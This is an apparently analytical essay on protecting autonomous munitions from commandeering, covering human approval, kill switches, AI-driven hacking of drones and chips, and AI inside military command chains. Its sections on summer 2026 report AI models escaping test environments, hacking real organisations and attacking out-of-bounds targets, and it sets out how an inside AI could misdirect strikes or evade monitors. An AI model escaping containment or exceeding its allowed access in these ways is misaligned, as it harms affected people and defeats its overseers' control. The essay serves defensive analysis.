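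Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or processing of raw data. Commanders without that information would have to hold their fire. This rule would prevent many deceptions, but it might also rule out most attacks beyond the operator's own sight, since digital cameras process everything they record. A more practical rule would require a second source of information that the munition's computer cannot alter, such as another drone's camera.

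### Approving a swarm or a later target

Suppose an army launches 30 munitions with a flight time of 40 minutes, and an operator needs 20 seconds to consider each attack. Approving the attacks one by one takes ten minutes, a quarter of the flight time. A single approval for all 30 takes 20 seconds, but then an attacker who deceives the operator once can get all 30 warheads released.

Existing rules leave room for group approvals. Gubrud and Altmann noted that the Pentagon's definition of target selection covers either one target or a specific group. They asked whether an operator with only one group to choose from could just say "Go". Spider's operator can fire several munitions at once. A designer could compromise by limiting the signing device to five munitions per approval. Approving thirty munitions would then take two minutes, and one mistaken approval would release at most five.

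Fire-and-forget munitions already complete their attacks alone once a human has fired them (CNAS 2021). This is reasonable for a missile that reaches a visible target in 20 seconds. But the example munition might find its target 35 minutes after launch, and an operator who gave approval before launch can't have judged that particular target. If the pre-launch approval lasts for the whole flight, anyone who takes over the munition in the air also gets a weapon with an enabled firing circuit.

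In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook called the popular standard of "meaningful human control" useless without further refinement and proposed judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. An arming circuit can enforce time limits fairly well and geographic limits less well. Discernment, such as telling an army truck from an ambulance, still depends on mission software or on a person who can see the target.

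### Remote off-switches

In 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment. In response, Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* letting owners disable captured weapons remotely, as people do with stolen phones. He later told a radio programme, "I probably shouldn't have called them kill switches", according to Marketplace's *Should weapons have kill switch* (2015).

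Phones can rely on a dense network of towers and internet connections, which battlefields rarely have. When Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* raised this problem, Zittrain suggested that the technology for directing drones securely over long distances might help. Even with good coverage, a captor who blocks the disabling signal still has a working weapon.

Zittrain's other suggestion avoids this weakness. Each weapon would need a permission that expires unless satellites renew it with a coded signal, so a captor who blocked the signal would eventually disable the weapon. The interval is hard to choose, because a thief could use a weapon for weeks if its permission lasted a month, but daily renewal would make an army depend on its satellites every day.

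A remote off-switch also gives an enemy something new to attack. Zittrain was more concerned that the switch might work when it should not, for example because an enemy had hacked it, than that it might fail. Similarly, tanks start without a key because crews could lose it in battle. Someone who steals the off-switch's credentials cannot aim the weapons but may be able to disable a whole fleet during an attack. Separate credentials for each weapon would limit the damage, as would requiring two officers to approve a fleet-wide shutdown.

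Who should hold the kill switch is a political question. Zittrain suggested that the supplying government might keep it, but expected many buyers to choose other suppliers. Under the White House memorandum, no supplier to the US government should be able to disable its military AI without the government's approval. The United States will find it hard to insist on this for itself while persuading allies to accept weapons that it can disable. Zittrain also warned that kill switches might encourage more arms transfers by reassuring suppliers, which would make matters worse if captors learned to bypass the switches.

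### The military case against approving every shot

Speed is the best argument against requiring approval for each shot. A rocket travelling at 300 metres a second covers six kilometres while an operator takes 20 seconds to decide. Even Gubrud and Altmann, who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, accepted exceptions for some supervised defences against missiles and artillery. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also argued against a uniform rule, because milder human control might be adequate for certain defensive systems. A battery commander could approve a period of defence instead of each interception, with hardware that limits the period and keeps the launchers pointed away from friendly airspace.

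Jamming is a harder problem for weapons that attack. If they cannot fire without a fresh approval, an enemy can protect an area by jamming it continuously. If jamming blocks 30% of approvals and the munitions waiting for them are lost, an army needs about 43% more munitions to make the same number of strikes. Requesting approval by radio can also help the enemy locate the munition.

The Modern War Institute essay replies that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors and navigation, so a weapon that keeps its full permissions acts on worse information. It recommends letting a jammed weapon continue to navigate, track targets and relay data, and letting it attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors agree. This argument is convincing about the danger of errors, but the military disadvantage remains. A munition that can only track an enemy column cannot stop it, and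 letting the munition attack based on its own sensors means giving up human approval for that shot. A fibre-optic cable could carry approvals despite jamming, but only as far as the cable reaches.

Human control also takes work. In its fiscal year 2011 report, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that a platoon using 20 of Spider's control units might need up to 86 disposable batteries, costing $2,400, in a 60-hour operation. Soldiers also lost the necessary skills without regular training. In its fiscal year 2018 report, DOT&E put the chance of completing a 72-hour mission without an essential failure at 81%, below the Army's requirement of 91%, which had already been lowered from 96%. Spider shows that such a system can be burdensome, but not how much of the burden comes from asking a person to approve each shot, because its batteries also power sensors and radios that an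 unattended network of munitions might need anyway.

These objections are weaker for approval at launch. An operator who is already preparing a munition can press one more button, connected by cable instead of radio so that jamming can't block the approval. Approval at launch would leave the munition unprotected in flight until the approval expired, but it would stop a thief from simply launching munitions taken from a depot. For long flights near civilians, an army could require a second approval before the attack, since a few seconds' delay there usually does less harm than a mistake.

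## How the safeguards fare against an AI attacking from outside

An AI attacking from outside has no key, no password and no role in the command chain, so it has to break in. The usual argument that it could do so has four steps:

1. Current AI models find and exploit software flaws cheaply and in large numbers.
2. Weapons contain software flaws.
3. Some of those flaws would give an attacker control.
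4. Therefore an AI with no valid access can commandeer weapons.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an attacker can exploit a flaw only by getting data to the software that contains it, and a munition switched off in a warehouse can't receive data.

### How well AI models break into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two. "The Last Ones" requires a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, and the other range requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved both.

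AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with a security firm. It follows many recommended practices for defending a network and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

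| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | – |
| Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

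The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The attack succeeded in all twelve runs, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even that would be very high for an attack that costs $168. But according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

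*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days (flaws unknown to a product's makers) in widely used software and mobile devices. The mobile devices are more relevant here because phones share some protections with weapons, including secure boot.

The first step of the argument is now about as well supported as such a claim can be. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found no clear sign that AI helped people complete whole attacks, but that evidence is out of date because the study tested models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

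An attacker may not need a leading company's permission either, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that such models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months. It found a smaller gap in later tests, though those tests predate the latest jumps in ability.

### The escapes of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safety refusals to measure their hacking ability. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that the models escaped the test environment through a zero-day in third-party software. They then used exposed credentials and further zero-days to reach the production database that held the answers to the test. The models took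 about 17,600 actions across cloud infrastructure, internal networks and source code systems, according to PentesterLab (2026). They did not tamper with Hugging Face's public models or datasets.

Scientific American reports that one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol and also mentions an unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a hard range, so a model that fails such a range may still do harm on real networks.

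Anthropic disclosed a week later that its models had left a test and hacked three organizations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and discovered that agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organizations. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems that summer. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that in most of these cases the models used basic means such as exposed credentials.

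The known targets were internet-connected companies and their servers. None of these accounts describes an attack on a weapon, a drone's radio link or an isolated military network. The incidents do show that a barrier depends on the software that enforces it, since OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the models as intended. A network with no outside connection would have been harder to break out of than a filtered one.

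Criminals and spies have started using similar tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said the attacks exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

### Flaws in drones and security chips

Weapons contain software flaws. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reported that Pentagon testers had found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people gained initial access in an hour and full control in a day, years before AI could have helped them. However, testers sometimes start with more access than an enemy would have.

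Drone autopilots are easier to study because some are open source. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) cites 889 defects that automated scans of ArduPilot found over four years. Many software defects are harmless, so this total is a poor guide to how many would help an attacker.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, looked for logic errors in ArduPilot and PX4. Conventional scans tend to miss these errors because they don't crash the software. One AI agent read the code and proposed flaws, a second wrote tests and ran them in a flight simulator, and a third checked the flight logs. Of the 428 flaws the first agent proposed, the researchers set aside 235 that needed hardware the simulator lacked. After more filtering and a manual review, they confirmed 105 new flaws. They used GPT-5.4, which is already several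 generations old.

Eight of the 105 were failures to enforce a safeguard. In one, an operator loads a mission into the PX4 autopilot and then adds a no-fly zone across its path. PX4 accepts the zone but does not reliably recheck the mission, so the drone may fly through the zone.

This is strong evidence that autopilots have flaws but weaker evidence that outsiders can use those flaws to take control. Most of the 105 flaws involve an operator's command that the autopilot handles badly. An outsider could not send such a command to a drone that authenticates its commands. If authentication is switched off, the outsider could already send commands and would hardly need a flaw.

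Flaws in the chips that enforce secure boot are more serious, because every later check depends on those chips. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in the firmware and circuit designs of three open-source projects for such chips, one of which ships in laptops. Scanning five targets once each found 27 previously unknown flaws that the projects' maintainers confirmed, at a total cost of about $407, or about $15 per flaw. Repeated scans of a sixth target brought the total to 64 confirmed findings, some of which may be duplicates.

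Not all of these would let someone bypass secure boot. Some are omitted precautions that matter only if the attacker also has physical access. The agents also tested their findings only in simulation. But a flaw in a chip's permanent program or circuitry remains for the life of the chip.

The agents in both studies had the source code. To attack closed software, an attacker must first reconstruct a readable version of the program from its machine code, which is slow, skilled work. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools that do much of this reconstruction. The agents found real flaws in closed-source drivers and helped find others in the firmware of small devices, which often contains old copies of open-source programs without the latest security fixes. Kuzyakin's claim to have broken into the Ukrainian Hornet's software with AI is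 therefore technically plausible, though still unverified.

Finding a flaw doesn't always let an attacker take control, since many flaws only crash a program. Bajaj and colleagues' agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, released early in the year, found a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system but couldn't use it to take control after two days of trying. A human expert solved the hardest step, and the agent did the rest. GPT-6 Astra has since exploited flaws that it found itself, so the need for an expert may already be disappearing.

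### Reaching the weapon

An AI trying to take over the example munition in flight would have at most 40 minutes, and the fastest attack on Zero Energy took about eight times as long. The comparison is rough because breaking into a munition is a different task, but an attacker would be wise to find the flaw in advance. That probably means studying a captured munition. The attacker also needs a transmitter within radio range of the next one. An AI in a data centre can do the analysis, but it needs people or machines on the battlefield to capture the munition and place the transmitter.

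Attacking the owner's computers is more promising than attacking the munition directly. The munition itself is much less like the networks in AISI's tests than are the office that writes its software, the stations that command it and the servers that store its keys. An AI that broke into the update system could get malicious software signed without access to a munition. Military networks may be better isolated and more closely watched than Zero Energy, and there is no public test of how an AI would fare against one.

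Agents may also attack the outside suppliers whose software weapon makers depend on. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than its predecessors did, although it had been told only to complete a cyber test.

The argument that an outside AI could take over autonomous weapons holds for drones that accept unauthenticated commands, and it is worrying for any weapon whose keys or updates come from ordinary networked computers. It is much weaker for a munition with its own key and an isolated update system, because the AI would need a captured munition, a flaw it can reach by radio, and help on the ground.

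### What AI changes about each safeguard

**Anti-tamper protection** loses some of its value because it works by delay, and AI shortens part of that delay. Suppose a laboratory needs one month to get the software out of a captured munition and five months to find a usable flaw in it. If AI cuts the second stage to a week, the whole job takes about five weeks instead of six months. AI speeds up the first stage less. It can help interpret measurements of a chip, but someone still has to open the enclosure without triggering the protection. In Bajaj and colleagues' firmware work, the AI agents asked the researchers to buy a particular radio receiver and operate devices by hand.

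AI also allows far more attempts once attackers have a copy of the software. If one scan costs $100 and has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw that gives control, a thousand scans cost $100,000, the price of five munitions, and have a 99% chance of finding at least one such flaw. The 99% figure assumes that the scans are independent, but they are only partly so. When MacDonald and colleagues scanned the same firmware five times, 16 of the 25 issues appeared in only one scan, so repetition helped. But in a separate test on 34 known flaws, two models missed the same ten of the 22 flaws that maintainers had fixed without an official advisory.

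**Command authentication** holds up best if the cipher is sound and the owner protects the key. An AI is no better than anyone else at guessing random keys or tags. It would do better to look for a mistake in the program that reads each message before checking its tag, or to steal the key from a server.

Anthropic's December results on ML-KEM and ML-DSA have made the soundness of ciphers less certain than it was a year ago. AES and hash functions, which protect most secret-key links, rest on different foundations, but an owner should still assume that AI will keep improving at this kind of mathematics.

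**Limits on place and time** are set partly by software and partly by physics. AI can find errors in geofence software, as it did in the PX4 autopilot. It cannot add energy to a battery, but it might choose a more damaging target within the munition's range, and do so faster than a human hijacker could.

**Fuzes** with their own launch sensors do not arm in response to false reports of a launch, however many an AI sends, but a drone that can launch itself remains a weakness. An AI can also run the same kind of search for flaws on any software inside the fuze.

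**Hardware-level human authorization** blocks an AI that controls the mission computer but cannot press the physical authorization button. The AI's obvious next move is to get an operator to press it. A skilled team might once have needed days to prepare false video or a plausible message, but an AI can produce them for many operators at once. This makes it more valuable for operators to have a second, independent source of information.

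### The same models in the defender's hands

Developers can use a model for everything an attacker with captured software can, and they can do so earlier. They also have the source code and design documents, and can fix a flaw before the weapon leaves the factory. MacDonald and colleagues built their system for this kind of early checking, and three chip projects have used it to check more than 800 proposed changes in four months. The system's findings were less accurate without the documents that describe a project's security assumptions, which suggests that defenders get more from the same model than outsiders do.

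In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to look for mistakes in a copy of their own research platform, and fixed several real ones. On a larger scale, the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

A munition whose mission computer runs Linux may sit in a warehouse for two years without receiving the patches published in that time, and attackers can use each patch to find the flaw in the older version. Most of those flaws would not matter in a munition, but its owner has to work out which ones do. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is particularly true of weapons, because an attacker's failed experiment costs a few dollars, while an army that installs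 a faulty patch may lose the use of its munitions. The advantage probably lies with defenders before a weapon is fielded and moves towards attackers as its software ages.

### Drone software with mathematical proofs

A defender can also try to eliminate whole classes of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to do this for vehicles. Its engineers rebuilt critical software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They relied on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, rather than only for the inputs someone tested.

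The engineers built on seL4, a small operating system core with a proof that programs in separate compartments cannot interfere with each other except through permitted channels. This let them leave ordinary software unproved, because it could run in one compartment without endangering the flight controls in another.

DARPA hired professional hackers, known as a red team, to attack the vehicles. Before the rebuild, they could easily take over the helicopter's computers. They tried again for six weeks in the summer of 2015, this time starting with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system, according to Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016). They failed to get from there to the flight controls.

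One red team's failure in six weeks would normally be weak evidence that a system could withstand an AI that can make thousands of attempts. The proof strengthens that evidence because, if it rules out a kind of flaw, more attempts do not improve the odds of finding one. The attacker has to look for a weakness outside the proof, such as an unproved program with too much access or a chip that does not behave as the proof assumes. MacDonald and colleagues report five confirmed flaws in one chip's circuit design, which shows that chips can depart from such assumptions.

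The main obstacle to formal verification has been labour. Verifying the roughly 9,000 lines of seL4 took about 20 person-years. Liang and colleagues put the code of the open autopilots at more than six million lines, which at the same rate would take over 13,000 person-years. DARPA has since pursued less labour-intensive methods. Its PROVERS programme is meant to let ordinary software engineers use formal verification. In the August 2025 finals of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 18 zero-days in widely used open-source software, according to Bajaj and colleagues, though finding flaws does not prove that none remain.

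AI could make proofs much easier to produce. A small, trusted program can check each proof, so the model that wrote it need not be reliable or even honest. People still have to check the specification, because a proof shows only that the software does what the specification requires. If the specification requires the munition to obey every fresh order with a valid tag, verified software will obey an order from someone who has stolen the key.

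## An AI inside the command chain

An inside AI, one that the military itself has put to work, doesn't need to steal a key or find a flaw in a munition. The command chain already acts on what it produces. The argument that it could get past the safeguards runs as follows:

1. The safeguards check whether an order or update is authorized, meaning that it came through the right channel with the right codes.
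2. Militaries are giving AI roles in producing, relaying and approving orders, and in writing weapon software.
3. An AI in one of these roles can cause a harmful order or update that passes every check.
4. Therefore safeguards that keep out a foreign hijacker need not stop an inside AI.

The conclusion is modest because it leaves open how likely such an order is. The first premise is too broad. It holds for command authentication, secure boot and coded arming, but a battery's charge and a fuze's launch sensors don't depend on authorization, so they limit an AI inside the command chain much as they limit anyone else.

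A harmful order caused by an AI counts as commandeering if an outsider has manipulated the AI or if the AI is pursuing an aim that nobody authorized, but not if the AI made a mistake. The signature on the order is equally valid in all three cases.

### AI in targeting and software

AI's best-documented military role is in choosing targets. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran that began on February 28, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The total reached 13,000 within a month. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told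 Fox News that planning took a fraction of the time it had taken in earlier conflicts of this scale. Sankar has a commercial interest in Maven, but its critics also describe it as fast.

Accounts differ on what the language models connected to Maven do. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Akram-Boshar's (2026) *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, the Trump administration acknowledged in a federal court case that it had also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran.

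Software also relays information and tasks between units. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, keeps drones from interfering with each other, and streams live video with AI analysis. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Delta and predicts that such software will eventually make decisions from detection to the choice of weapon.

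The evidence that AI approves attacks is much weaker. Under current American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike a target. The argument holds without that part of the second premise, because an AI that produces what the commander reads can influence the decision without making it.

AI also writes military software. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, encourages this but sets conditions. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires much the same review and testing for it as for human-written code. Developers must also record which models and significant datasets they used. Harper (2026) noted in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that staff could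 be held responsible if something goes wrong.

These rules are sensible, but they depend on someone correctly judging which functions are critical. Target recognition obviously is critical. An operator who approves attacks also relies on the map on the control station, but the code that draws it might look like a mere convenience.

Teams at the Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. This is good evidence that reviewers read the code, but weaker evidence that they would notice a deliberate flaw, since most of the rejected code probably contains only ordinary mistakes.

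An attacker may also corrupt the coding tool itself. According to War on the Rocks, in July 2025 an attacker inserted an instruction for the AI to wipe users' systems into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with over 964,000 installations. The corrupted version remained available for two days and did no damage only because the attacker had made a syntax error. Amazon Q is a commercial product, but a weapons developer using a coding assistant corrupted in the same way would have an AI inside its organization acting on an attacker's instructions.

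### Is the software itself a weapon?

CSIS argues that software, like a drone, can meet Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon. If a program combines sensor data, picks the targets and commands the drones that hit them, the program makes the lethal decision and the drones only carry it out. CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any "agent", whether it is part of a munition or software that commands one.

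This would help protect against commandeering, because the planner, which could send a munition to the wrong target, would need its own cybersecurity, anti-tamper protection and two senior reviews. The directive currently requires these only for the munition.

How much the proposed definition would cover depends on its wording. Maven would fall outside it, because Maven only recommends targets and a commander decides. But CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include Maven and perhaps a program that only summarises intelligence reports. The narrow version leaves out most of the AI now in use, while the broad one might require senior officials to review hundreds of office tools. A workable rule would probably cover something in between, such as software whose output goes into an attack order.

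CSIS wants the United States to field this software faster because it considers Ukraine and Russia to be ahead, and hijacking is not its main concern.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. American officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible.

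The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Between 2013 and 2016 it gained a fence, three public entrances and a painted sports field, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. But it was still labelled as part of the base in the data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied to Central Command, the headquarters running the operation. Central Command officers reportedly used that data to produce the strike coordinates without checking that it was current.

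An intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Other reported failures came closer to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

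The role of AI is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. By September, the Pentagon's own inquiry had reportedly found heavy reliance on AI and compressed timelines, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which was summarising American reports, Palantir's spokesperson answered that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

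These accounts are more compatible than they sound. A program can correctly process a wrong record while its users assume it has checked the record. In that case, the software did what its maker promised, but relying on it still contributed to the deaths.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public does not know what Maven displayed to the officers who approved the strike, or whether the ignored alerts appeared in Maven or in another program. It is also unclear whether anyone requested target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target.

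The Minab strike is the best available evidence for the third premise, because an order with a disastrous error passed through a working command chain. Nobody commandeered the missile, and nothing suggests that an AI meant to cause the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, hardware-level human authorization would not have helped, because an officer with a signing device would have seen the correct coordinates of a building the database listed as military and approved the strike.

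A recent satellite image might have helped if it had reached the officer without passing through the database. Semafor pointed out that reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

Speed makes such checks harder but doesn't rule them out. Comparing recent images of 1,000 targets, at half an hour per target, would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. They could check fixed buildings before the war began. The main difficulty might be finding the analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career, and that as early as 2017 he could barely fill the posts.

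### Five positions for an inside AI

An inside AI can only misuse the position it has, so the safeguards that still bind it depend on its job.

| Position | What it could cause | What still binds | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: drafts mission orders | An attack on the wrong target | Endurance; limits that someone else sets; an approver with separate information | Command authentication; anti-tamper protection; the fuze |
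| Adviser: summarises intelligence and recommends targets | A sincere but mistaken order from a commander | Endurance; an approver with separate information | Command authentication; anti-tamper protection; the fuze |
| Software author: writes code for weapons or control stations | A harmful update with a valid signature | A fuze and arming circuit that updates cannot change; human review; testing | Secure boot; anti-tamper protection |
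| Key custodian: issues and cancels keys | Valid keys for the wrong party, or none for the right one | Endurance; keys that people hold offline; a second custodian | Command authentication |
| Monitor: watches for trouble | A missing alarm, or a false one that grounds a fleet | Any safeguard that works without an alarm | Off-switches |

Suppose the planner for the example munition drafts an order to attack a village 30 km away. If a separate office has signed a map that limits the munition to a square five kilometres across, the munition will not attack the village. If the planner also draws the map, it will draw the square around the village. The geofence hardware and cryptography are the same in both cases, so the village is protected only when someone other than the planner has to approve the map.

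The adviser is the hardest to constrain because it needs no access to any weapon. It only produces text and images for a commander to read, and a commander who had to verify every line independently would have no use for an adviser. Having several sources of information helps, but it doesn't guarantee a correct decision. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. He authorized his men to fire, they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved, and his sources were about as separate as a commander could hope for in a firefight.

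Ramos thinks an AI that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome. An army that refused to use AI advisers would lose that benefit, so relying on human commanders alone also carries risk.

When an AI writes the weapon's software, the fuze and the arming circuit are more important safeguards than anything in the mission computer. A harmful update can still misdirect an approved attack, but it cannot supply the approval unless the same AI also wrote the program that runs the operator's signing device. An army could therefore assign the two programs to different teams using different tools. The instruction's record of models would let investigators find every program a model had worked on, but only after someone had reason to suspect that model.

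There is less reason to put an AI in charge of keys, because making and loading them is repetitive work that ordinary software does predictably. An army might still want to use one, since with 10,000 separately keyed munitions it has to decide constantly which ones to stop trusting. An AI could recommend those decisions and leave a person to carry them out. The crew that loads approvers' public keys before launch could also check them against a printed list, which would reveal any approver no commander had appointed.

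A monitor can do little harm alone, because it cannot order an attack. It is dangerous because people rely on it to catch another system's failures. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, lists the ability to cut a system off among the White House memorandum's requirements, but that ability is of little use if the monitor fails to report a problem. Permissions that expire avoid this weakness because they end without a warning from the monitor.

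### Dividing the roles

An obvious reply to the argument is that no single system needs to hold every role. An army can use one AI to plan and another to monitor, and give neither the keys for signing orders. This is good advice, and it prevents the more dramatic scenarios, in which one program picks a target, signs the order and hides the evidence.

The American military is already divided in this way, mostly by accident. CSIS complains that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each building their own software to connect sensors and weapons. It wants a shared layer that could, for example, let an Army surveillance drone direct a Navy munition that is closer to the target. The separate systems are wasteful, but they limit a corrupted planner to misdirecting one service's weapons. In the shared layer, it might reach every service's weapons.

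Dividing the roles among separate systems has two limits. First, the adviser's role is enough by itself to produce a wrong strike, so separating it from the other roles does not prevent one. Second, the separate systems may run on the same model. If the planner and the monitor are copies of one model, a flaw from its training affects both, which makes it a common-cause failure. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the government intends to bring in several rival AI companies quickly so that it does not depend on any one of them. That policy would also help here if the rivals' models checked each other instead of each running a separate part of the force.

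### Keeping the keys offline

People can also keep the signing keys on devices with no network connection. An AI inside the command chain could then draft an order but never send one. This removes almost all of the key custodian's power and prevents any AI from launching an attack that no person has seen.

Requiring a person to sign each order does not help when the person signs because the AI's account of the target is convincing. The protection also weakens as the number of orders grows. At 1,000 targets a day, one officer signing every order around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target, and that mistakes will follow. More officers would allow more time for each order, but an army that bought its software to save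 staff may be reluctant to supply them.

### Models that check one another

A second model could review every order from the planning model before a person sees it. If one in 1,000 of the planning model's recommended targets is a serious mistake, 13,000 strikes would include 13 mistakes. A second model that catches 90% of them would leave about one. But if it relies on the same faulty database as the planning model, it might catch only 10%, which would leave about 12.

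At Minab, any model that relied on the target database would probably have treated the school as a military building. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Such a checker would be useful even if it were a much weaker model than the planner, because it would use separate data.

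Models may also share blind spots, as the two that MacDonald and colleagues tested on known flaws in chip firmware did.

Carelessness is another risk. If a military scores its models on how many targets they process, both the planner and the checker may learn to skip slow verification steps. Senior officers reportedly responded to a similar incentive before the Minab strike, when they set aside warnings for expediency.

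An army could instead score the checker on the mistakes it catches. It could also show the checker only the finished order and evidence from a separate source, so that the planner's account of the target does not influence the checker's judgment.

### The untrusted employee

The most general objection comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They expect people to control AI largely with methods that organisations already use, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its job requires. They also doubt that organisations would hand consequential decisions to a system that had not first proved reliable in less important work.

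Guarding against an AI inside the command chain should be familiar work for militaries, which have dealt with spies and traitors for centuries. They limit who may see a document, require two people for dangerous tasks and investigate unusual behaviour. An AI is in some ways easier to manage than a human suspect, because its owner can test it on thousands of invented missions, record everything it produces and restore an earlier version.

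This view seems mostly right for the planner, the software author and the key custodian. Ordinary access controls restrict them, and the main risk is that an army in a hurry will not apply those controls. There is less reason to expect organisations to be cautious. At Minab, staff relied on software to catch outdated intelligence, although its maker did not think the software was meant to do that.

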